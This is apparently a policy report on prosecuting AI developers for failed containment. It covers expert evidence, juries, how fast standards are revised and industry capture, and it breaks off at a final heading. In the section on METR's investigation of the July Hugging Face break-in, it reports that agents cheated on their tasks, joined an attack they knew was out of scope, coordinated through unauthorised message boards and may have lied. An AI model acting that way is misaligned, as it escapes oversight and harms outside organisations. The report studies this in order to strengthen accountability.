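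Under *Part 19 Expert Evidence* of the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. The side calling the expert must disclose anything it knows that might reasonably undermine the expert's reliability or impartiality. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) added that experts must disclose adverse findings against them, even resolved ones.

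In the United States, the Supreme Court made federal judges the gatekeepers of scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* explains that the Court gave judges a non-exhaustive list of criteria, including whether testing could prove the theory wrong, how often the technique produces errors, whether the work has been peer reviewed, and whether scientists generally accept it.

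Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has required the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's long-serving reporter, explains that the change rejects earlier rulings that had left defects in reliability for the jury to weigh. In commentary quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the committee also says that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective.

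### Why AI safety strains these rules

Suppose a prosecution expert testifies that AI agents had a 1 in 50 chance of escaping a test environment. Under either country's rules, the judge would want to know how often the method behind that estimate had been right before. Testers can check a breathalyser's accuracy on samples with a known alcohol content, but nobody has a comparable record for the containment of AI agents. Known escapes are few, each environment is different, and outsiders rarely know how many test runs passed without incident.

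Evaluators are still developing their methods. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it relied partly on the company's answers to a new "assurance checklist" to be confident that its results were not misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation a big step forward but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. An expert who used the same approach in court would have to tell the jury that part of the opinion rested on the defendant's assurances.

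Excluding weak expert evidence would put the company at a disadvantage, because it has the burden of proof. If the judge excluded every estimate of the risk as unreliable, the company could lose because nobody could measure what it had to prove. Admitting both sides' experts and letting them explain their uncertainty is fairer to the company, but it leaves the jury with more evidence to weigh.

Many experts work for a developer or rely on one for access. English court rules deal with this by requiring experts to disclose such ties, so the other side can ask an engineer about a salary or shares. But disclosure does not give the court an independent engineer with the same knowledge.

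### What judges and jurors understand

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a stratified random sample of 400 American state judges. Most supported the gatekeeping role that *Daubert* gave them, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, meaning that a test could prove a theory wrong, and about as few showed a clear understanding of error rates. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better.

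*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000) tested whether a study's design and its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected judges' decisions to admit it as evidence. Neither did, and only 17% of the judges would have admitted the study. But judges with scientific training rated the well-designed study higher, and a study whose result could have had another explanation lower, than untrained judges did.

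More recently, CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, reported that judges on average underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers, lay people and even some forensic practitioners do. Judges with more training also said they excluded more evidence, but this is self-reported and does not show that they excluded the right evidence.

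Jurors have similar difficulties. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff and colleagues gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written account of a trial that included a defence expert's study. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a less obvious flaw. In England, Cheryl Thomas (2010) showed 797 jurors the same simulated trial and found that only 31% fully understood the judge's directions on the law in the terms the judge had used. A written summary raised this to 48%. English judges must now generally give their directions in writing.

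None of these studies concerned AI, and those that used written summaries left out cross-examination, which may expose flaws that jurors would otherwise miss. But the studies are a good reason not to assume that a court will spot a badly designed safety test on its own. They also suggest that training and clearer documents help.

### Ways of helping the court

The least expensive remedy already exists in English criminal courts, which must direct the experts to confer before trial unless this is unnecessary. The experts must then write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. No party may encourage an expert to avoid agreement. In a case like the one imagined against OpenAI, the experts could probably agree on when the agents got out, which barrier failed and what a stronger one would have cost. However, two experts from the same small industry may share an assumption that an outsider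 would have questioned, and the jury would then never hear about it.

A court-appointed expert could be more independent. In England, however, a criminal court can order a single joint expert only for co-defendants, not for the prosecution and the defence. According to the Criminal Bar Association's *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, the Law Commission's 2011 report on expert evidence made recommendations on court-appointed experts and proposed a statutory reliability test. The government did not legislate for the test. *‘A new and more rigorous approach’ to expert evidence* reports that the government instead asked the committee that writes the court rules to make experts supply more information about reliability.

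American federal judges can already appoint their own experts but seldom do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging reported in 1993 that only a fifth of the federal trial judges who answered their survey had ever appointed one. In the best-known example, in 1996, a judge overseeing thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases in question. A similar panel could examine a test environment, but it would need the developer's records and possibly the model.

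Other courts have experts sit with the judge. England's Admiralty Court, for example, can sit with assessors, experienced mariners who advise the judge on seamanship. This suits a judge sitting alone. In a jury trial, the jurors need the advice, and they should hear it in open court, where both sides can challenge it. A specialist judge would fit more easily into a jury trial, and could screen the experts better and write clearer directions, but the jury would still reach the verdict. Parliament could instead give these trials to a judge sitting with technical members, but the defendant would lose the right to a jury.

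For AI, combining joint expert statements with a court-appointed evaluator looks the most promising. The evaluator would be most useful where the experts disagree about something testable, such as whether a stronger barrier would have held.

### What METR could establish about the July break-in

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to the technical evidence such a trial would need. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They were able to establish a good deal:

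- The agents belonged almost entirely to two models, an internal research prototype and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible by accident, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.
- Agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway.
- Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored, and not to steal the answers.

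Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

To learn this, the investigators needed around 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had used, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They also used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data, and they substantially revised their findings. An expert who testified in good faith after the first visit would have given the court a less accurate account.

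A defence barrister could still question the investigation on several points. There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and in one case described plainly deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. English rules require an expert who relies on someone else's findings to identify that person and give their qualifications. That requirement does not obviously suit the AI agents' analysis, which runs to well over a thousand pages.

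METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and in a criminal trial the side calling it as a witness would have to disclose this. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

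For a court, the largest gap in the inquiry is that METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards. OpenAI did examine why the safeguards had failed in its own investigation, described in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The potential defendant therefore conducted the fullest inquiry into the question that would decide the verdict.

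The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own inquiries. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that other experts want a US federal agency to investigate AI companies. An investigator with legal powers could demand all the transcripts on the first day and would not depend on a company's goodwill for future access.

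### How the other candidates compare

Developers have the most knowledge and the best access, since they can rerun a test or inspect a model's reasoning whenever they like. In practice, this has not been enough. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, and Anthropic was slow to notice its own three intrusions. Both companies had the evidence and the staff to interpret it, but nobody looked in time or acted on what they saw.

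AI safety institutes also have relevant technical knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and its testing is probably the best public source of evidence on what safeguards do, as long as developers keep co-operating. It has less experience judging whether a company's precautions as a whole were adequate.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers, but its record is short. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that about a dozen officials from the office, a related unit and the Commission's research centre had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission concluded that it had enough in-house expertise to do without the outside consultants it can use for such reviews. Finding these faults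 is a good sign, and the office has other staff, but checking a text against a law takes different skills from checking whether a test environment can contain an AI agent.

Standards committees can draw on engineers from many companies and countries, which gives them broader experience than any one developer has. But they have no right to inspect a developer's unreleased models or incident records, so they must rely on what their members know and are free to share.

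A specialist public body can bring technical knowledge to court by preparing cases itself. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a guide for its investigators and prosecutors on instructing experts. An AI regulator could prepare cases in the same way, with the institute's staff as expert witnesses.

### Knowing what a safeguard does and judging whether it was enough

Technical knowledge settles only part of the dispute. Suppose the experts on both sides agree that a developer's test environment had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, that a stronger one would have cut this to 1 in 1,000 but delayed the test by three weeks, and that two engineers had asked for the stronger one. The jury still has to decide whether it was reasonable to go ahead without it. An engineer can testify that most laboratories would have waited, which is useful evidence, but has no special training in how much danger a company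 may impose on other people.

Jurors may be able to judge AI safety practice once somebody has explained the facts, but hindsight is a serious obstacle because a trial over a failure to prevent harm always takes place after the harm. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision not to pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were given the same information but also told that a flood had happened found the city negligent. Instructions intended to reduce the effect made no significant difference.

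Researchers could test directly whether courts can do the second task when helped with the first. They would write an agreed technical statement about a fictional AI incident and give it to many mock juries, varying the strength of the precautions, the amount of damage and the prestige of the experts. Success would mean three things:

- Juries convict more often as the precautions get weaker.
- Different juries reach similar verdicts on the same facts.
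- The verdict does not change when only the damage or the expert's reputation does.

Engineers with no ties to a developer, and a panel of regulators, should judge the same cases as the juries, because they may be just as prone to hindsight bias. If the juries did about as well as these specialists, the argument for taking the decision away from them on grounds of competence would be weak. If the juries did much worse even with the facts agreed, better expert witnesses would not solve the problem, and Parliament would have a reason to give a code or standard more weight.

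## How quickly each benchmark can be revised

An outdated code or standard is more dangerous the more weight it carries in court. If it is only one factor among several, a prosecutor can tell the jury that AI has changed since it was written. But if it is a safe harbour, the jury must acquit a developer that followed it, however old it is.

### How long each one has taken

Skansen's managing director arranged the bribes in 2013, and the jury convicted the company in February 2018. A jury can consider what the industry knew at the time of the offence without waiting for anyone to revise a text. But other companies learn the result only when the case ends, by which time the practices in question are several years old.

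Ministers could revise guidance faster than they do. Parliament created the fraud offence in October 2023, the Home Office published its guidance in November 2024, and the offence took effect in September 2025. The minister can now revise that guidance without a vote in Parliament but is not required to, and the bribery guidance still dates from March 2011.

Regulators' codes have taken roughly as long. Companies had to start applying Ofcom's first safety measures 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law. Australia's first industry codes took effect 20 months after the regulator requested them, and the search engine code went out of date while the regulator was still reviewing it. In September 2024, American prosecutors received their first questions to ask about companies' use of AI, and they received the next set in December 2026.

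Europe's technical standards have been much slower. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then a second, August 2025, which the Commission had set in an updated request that June. The public enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard in the set, is dated October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text in July 2026, and it gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the original request.

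Developers can revise their benchmarks the fastest. The changelog in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine versions: one in September 2023, one in October 2024, two in spring 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Each of the last four came out four to six weeks after the previous one. Other companies revise less often. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in late September 2026 it was still working on a framework to cover the practices it had adopted since the July break-in.

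### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

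At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double about 11 times in the 41 months that EN 18286 took, increasing by a factor of more than 2,000.

This is only an illustration, because growth was slower for much of that period. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the same 41 months would include about six doublings, a nearly 60-fold increase. The table uses both rates and counts from calendar month to calendar month.

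| Benchmark | Dated case | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court verdict | Skansen: end of 2013 to verdict | 50 | 14 | 7 |
| Ministers' guidance | Fraud: Act to guidance | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Ministers' guidance | Fraud: Act to start of offence | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| Prosecutors' guidance | US: first AI questions to second set | 27 | 7 or 8 | 4 |
| Regulator's code | Ofcom: Act to first safety measures | 17 | 5 | 2 |
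| Co-regulated code | Australia: request to first codes in force | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286: request to citation | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| Developer's framework | Anthropic: average gap between versions | 4 | 1 | Less than 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Most measure how long it took to produce a first text, while the rows for prosecutors and Anthropic measure the time between versions. A revision should be quicker than a first text because its authors have something to start from.

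Some precautions remain sensible as models improve. Keeping an agent's logs and naming the person who approves a risky test make sense whether the agent's time horizon is one hour or 27 hours, the figure Kinniment and colleagues give for the best public models on newer, harder tasks. Precautions go out of date when they depend on what an agent cannot do. For example, a test environment may have seemed secure because last year's agents failed to get out of it, and a daily review may have been enough when the agent could do little in a day.

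METR has had trouble keeping its measure up to date. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It was also adding longer tasks so that models would not reach the top of the scale. A code that set a limit using a test like this would sometimes need a new test as well as a new limit.

### What late standards did to the AI Act

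Part of the delay came from the size of the job. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes a committee with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, the largest that anyone in the standards community had seen. Smith adds elsewhere that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. A standard on containing experimental agents would face the same difficulty. But European standards also run late on familiar subjects. The revision of one for cement, for example, has been going on for over a decade.

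In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the exceptional procedure:

1. A small group of experts already working on the standards finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The ordinary working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, which stays open to all national members and interested groups.
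4. If the result is positive, the standards bodies skip the formal vote and publish. They deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that specialists involved in the work strongly opposed the decision, and that critics thought it broke the standards bodies' own rules. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and said they had to balance speed against inclusiveness.

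The fourth step would be the most troubling in a criminal case. Suppose an engineer points out during the enquiry that a recommended barrier does not stop a known method of escape. The standards bodies could publish the text anyway and correct it in the next version. If Parliament had attached a presumption to the standard, a developer could rely on the faulty version until then. Parliament could prevent this by withholding the presumption from any clause with an unresolved safety objection.

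The fast track was supposed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October, European Parliament Research reported that all except EN 18286 were still under development.

By then legislators had changed the timetable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, states that complying with the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. The regulation postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act by 16 months from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

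Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not change. The Omnibus may also add to the standards bodies' work, because it requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together.

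Parliament could avoid this problem by bringing a failure-to-prevent offence into force without a finished standard, then adding the presumption once a suitable standard existed. If the offence had to wait for the standard, any company that did not want the offence would benefit from every missed deadline.

### Why a quick revision can be a bad one

On 13 November 2025, CMS saw no firm sign of a broad delay to the AI Act, but the Omnibus was in force less than nine months later. The EU therefore postponed a set of duties in far less time than it took to produce one standard. This is partly because changing a date is easier than writing technical requirements. Most other ways of weakening a text are also easier, since someone can delete a precaution in a minute but may need months to design and test a replacement.

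Anthropic's changelog shows how quickly a company can strengthen or weaken its own rules. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it required itself to disclose when it had redacted a public report, but it also stopped giving the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees. Its original promise to pause, which GovAI describes, lasted 29 months before the February rewrite replaced it.

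The July version also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic specified that a model would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Four months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought it already had, based on an assessment by METR colleagues. Anthropic's explanation, that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing growth, was reasonable, but a court should still be wary of a definition that the defendant revised shortly before it mattered.

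Public procedures are slower partly because they include checks that a company's own policy lacks. Ofcom's drafts go through a consultation and then Parliament, whereas the public gets no notice period to object to a new version of Anthropic's policy.

Frequent revision can also lower the quality of the work. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive model assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A regulator that tried to issue a new code with every doubling of the time horizon would probably have the same problem.

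### Keeping a text current without making it easy to weaken

One solution is to put a code's lasting principles in its main text and the details that will need updating in an annex. The principles could require a developer to use a test environment strong enough for the agents it is testing, check that strength before testing each new model, and be able to stop a test quickly. The annex could list the barriers, tests and response times that currently satisfy those principles. The regulator would replace the annex whenever necessary, while Parliament would have to approve changes to the principles.

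Two of the proposals for regulators' rules include regular reviews, at least yearly in the FRONTIER Act and every six months in ControlAI's draft bill. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a little over threefold in six months. A six-month review looks more suitable for an annex on containment, while a record-keeping rule could probably be reviewed yearly.

The regulator should be able to strengthen the annex quickly but should have to consult before weakening it. It could make urgent additions through a shortened procedure, like Ofcom's for minor amendments. Some changes would be hard to classify, such as replacing human monitors with an automated system that reacts faster but misses different things. The regulator should treat such changes as possible weakenings and consult on them.

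If each annex expired after 12 months unless the regulator renewed it, a regulator could not leave an old annex in force by doing nothing. A developer that followed a lapsed annex could still show it to the jury as evidence, but would lose any presumption or safe harbour attached to it. The principles would stay in force, so there would be no gap in the law. Developers would also have a reason to press for renewal, whereas under a permanent safe harbour they might prefer the old text.

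Companies also need time to adapt to a new text. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company can take 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. If an annex changed more often than that, it could apply only to measures a developer can introduce quickly, such as closing an outgoing connection. Larger changes would need a transition period.

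Finally, the court has to know which version applies. As with Ofcom's codes, it should be the one in force at the relevant time, so a court would need a dated copy of every version, with the changes marked. Anthropic's changelog partly provides this, but for the February 2026 rewrite it only links to a summary, so lawyers would have to compare the old and new texts themselves.

When an offence depends on harm, it is harder to decide which version of the annex applies. Suppose a developer runs a test on 10 March with one open connection, which the annex permits. An agent uses the connection to copy itself to an outside server. On 1 April a new annex prohibits open connections, and on 20 April the copy damages another company's systems. Under Slabe's proposal, the offence is arguably not complete until the damage occurs, so a court that applied the version in force on that date would judge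 the March test by a rule introduced after it. Parliament should require courts to use the version in force when the developer took, or failed to take, the relevant precaution. The March annex would then apply to the open connection, and the April annex to whatever the developer did from 1 April to find the copy.

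## How far industry can shape each benchmark

Every revision of a benchmark gives the companies it binds another chance to weaken it. Capture occurs when a rule-maker comes to favour the interests of those it should constrain. Industry's participation in drafting does not prove capture, because companies also know the most about the technology. The stricter test that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) requires evidence that an industry acted to change a policy and that the policy then moved away from the public interest.

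### Five routes to capture

A developer could influence the benchmark in five main ways:

- Membership: the company's staff sit on the body that writes the text. This matters most for standards committees and for codes that trade associations draft.
- Control of information: the rule-maker can learn how well a precaution works only from the company. Regulators, AI safety institutes and prosecutors all depend on developers' records, and in court a developer's own engineers may be the best-informed witnesses.
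- Lobbying: the company presses ministers, legislators or officials for a weaker text. Ministers' guidance is an easy target because it can change without a vote in Parliament.
- Movement of staff: officials may go easy on a possible future employer, or bring a former employer's assumptions with them. David Green, who ran the Serious Fraud Office when it agreed its first deferred prosecution agreements, joined the law firm Slaughter and May after leaving in 2018. The UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research. There is no sign that either move weakened a rule, and an institute that refused to hire from developers would have few experienced applicants.
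- Selective settlement: the company settles the cases it might lose and fights the ones it expects to win.

Companies can influence court precedents mainly by choosing which cases to settle. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted "repeat players", such as insurers, with people who go to court once. A repeat player cares about the rule as well as the money, so it may pay generously to settle a case that could set a bad precedent, then take one with better facts to appeal. Over time the precedents favour it, even if every judge is impartial. Some victims never sue, as when Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI.

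Industry has less scope to shape a criminal offence, because a company cannot end a prosecution by paying the victim. A developer could still seek a settlement with prosecutors whenever its precautions looked poor, and go to trial only when they looked good. Appeal courts would then develop the law mainly on facts that suited defendants. But prosecutors also have future cases to consider, and can refuse to settle a case they want a court to decide.

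### Who writes the European AI standards

The fullest evidence on membership concerns JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025), mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. The group identified 143 people, of whom 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

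The group could not confirm every name, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, including all 143, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on how many of the other 57 worked for them. The group saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn, so they may be overrepresented.

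The European Commission's statements conflict. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. A year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform open only to participants. The difference may come partly from the "independents" category. If all 24 consultants counted as independent, Corporate Europe Observatory's figure for industry would fall to 38%.

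A head count also doesn't show that a large company can have a say in several countries' votes. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join one in each country where it has a branch. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader has to present the position agreed by its national committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the 89 people on the British committee.

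It is harder to show that this weakened the standards. According to the group's sources, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as Europe's standard on quality management. That text treats risk as risk to the organisation, and one expert feared that it would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The committee went through it line by line and kept what fitted European law. The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate. Nobody has proved that, but legislators gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

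### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

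The European Commission replied that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee. It opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission said the committee would lose every engineer who worked for an AI provider. That is a good reason to let those engineers take part, but not a reason to keep the public from knowing who employs them. The Commission also argued that releasing minutes and other preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

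CEN and CENELEC answered that anyone can comment on a draft through a national member during the public enquiry. They also said they had publicised the AI work more than usual, through a website and a newsletter. The EU also funds groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests to take part. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in all the working groups, and Small Business Standards convenes the one responsible for EN 18286, the quality management standard. The EU-funded groups can argue over the wording but cannot vote on the final text.

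In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its oversight but that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had ordered disclosure of finished standards without deciding whether the public could also see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

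Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, subjects standards to meaningful review, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press for greater transparency and made several suggestions. The finding clears the Commission of neglecting its duties but does not establish that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies.

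### Lobbying over the EU code of practice

Outside experts drafted the EU's code on general-purpose models, so companies had to persuade them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that developers had their own workshops, while about 350 other organisations attended crowded meetings where they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

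Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The clearest sign of industry influence on the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states asking, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk instead of one that every signatory must assess. The third draft made that change, and discrimination is not among the four risks named in the final code. It is more debatable whether this harmed the public. The AI Act defines systemic risk by the abilities of the most advanced models,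 and much simpler systems can discriminate too, so the drafters may have been convinced that assessing this risk should be optional.

Companies seem to have resisted safety measures less than copyright measures. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies' pushback on outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" their opposition on copyright. They might fight harder over safety if the text could be used to help convict them.

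*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported another complaint, that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working for the AI Office. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Even in that limited role, they could leave an inconvenient objection out of a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict.

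### The federal bill that Anthropic circulated

A developer can also offer legislators a complete draft bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act is stricter on both points.

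Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. In response to criticism, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Legislators often ask companies for drafts, and Anthropic understands its own technology better than their staff do. The bill shows what one developer wanted, but it has not changed the law. Publishing it let critics object to particular clauses while Anthropic could still revise them.

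### Boeing and the aviation regulator

In aviation, a company's influence over its regulator contributed to deaths. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing ran this work through a unit of its own employees, who reported to Boeing managers. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the engineers who responded to an internal survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure.

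The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended it to operate at low speeds. In its 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about this change. The group, which was responsible for training requirements, then deleted references to the software from its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals and training also left it out. The software was a factor in both fatal crashes.

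The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also lobbied for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. The law took effect about three weeks before the first crash, but the FAA had certified the aircraft the year before, so that lobbying could not have caused the failure. Boeing caused the damage by withholding information, in a system where its own managers supervised the people checking its designs.

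The FAA needed Boeing's knowledge because its own staff could not have checked every part of an airliner. Congress therefore let the agency keep delegating checks to manufacturers when it reformed the system in 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who joined the company units that did the checks, and prohibited interference with their work. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own containment tests would need similar protections for the engineers who ran them.

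### Disclosure, balanced membership and public funding

The easiest reform would be to publish the affiliations of the people who write standards. This would expose colleagues who claim to represent different countries independently, and consultants could name the clients paying for their time. Parliament could require these disclosures before a standard carries any weight in a criminal trial. It could also require a defendant to disclose whether its staff had drafted the clause it relied on, much as expert witnesses must disclose their ties.

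Disclosure would not change who holds the votes. Limiting each corporate group to one voice would help, but CEN and CENELEC would have to apply the limit across all their national members. Strict quotas could backfire on a subject such as how to contain AI agents, where many of the people with practical experience work for developers. It may be better to let these experts explain what is feasible and give the final vote to people with no stake in the result.

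Those people need money to take part. The European Commission gives the four societal groups a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards on every subject. SBS (2024), the small-business group and one of the recipients, credits EU funding with strong improvements but says small firms are still underrepresented. The money helps these groups shape AI standards only if it funds work on the AI committee. The environmental group has a place on that committee but, according to the Commission, seems only to monitor its work.

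Checking developers' technical claims independently costs more than attending standards meetings. The computing credits that METR and Redwood used to investigate the July break-in were worth roughly what the European trade unions' group receives in a year for all its standards work. Independent experts would need a similar budget to check a developer's claim about a test environment, and they would also need access to the environment.

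## Whether the public can read the standards that decide guilt

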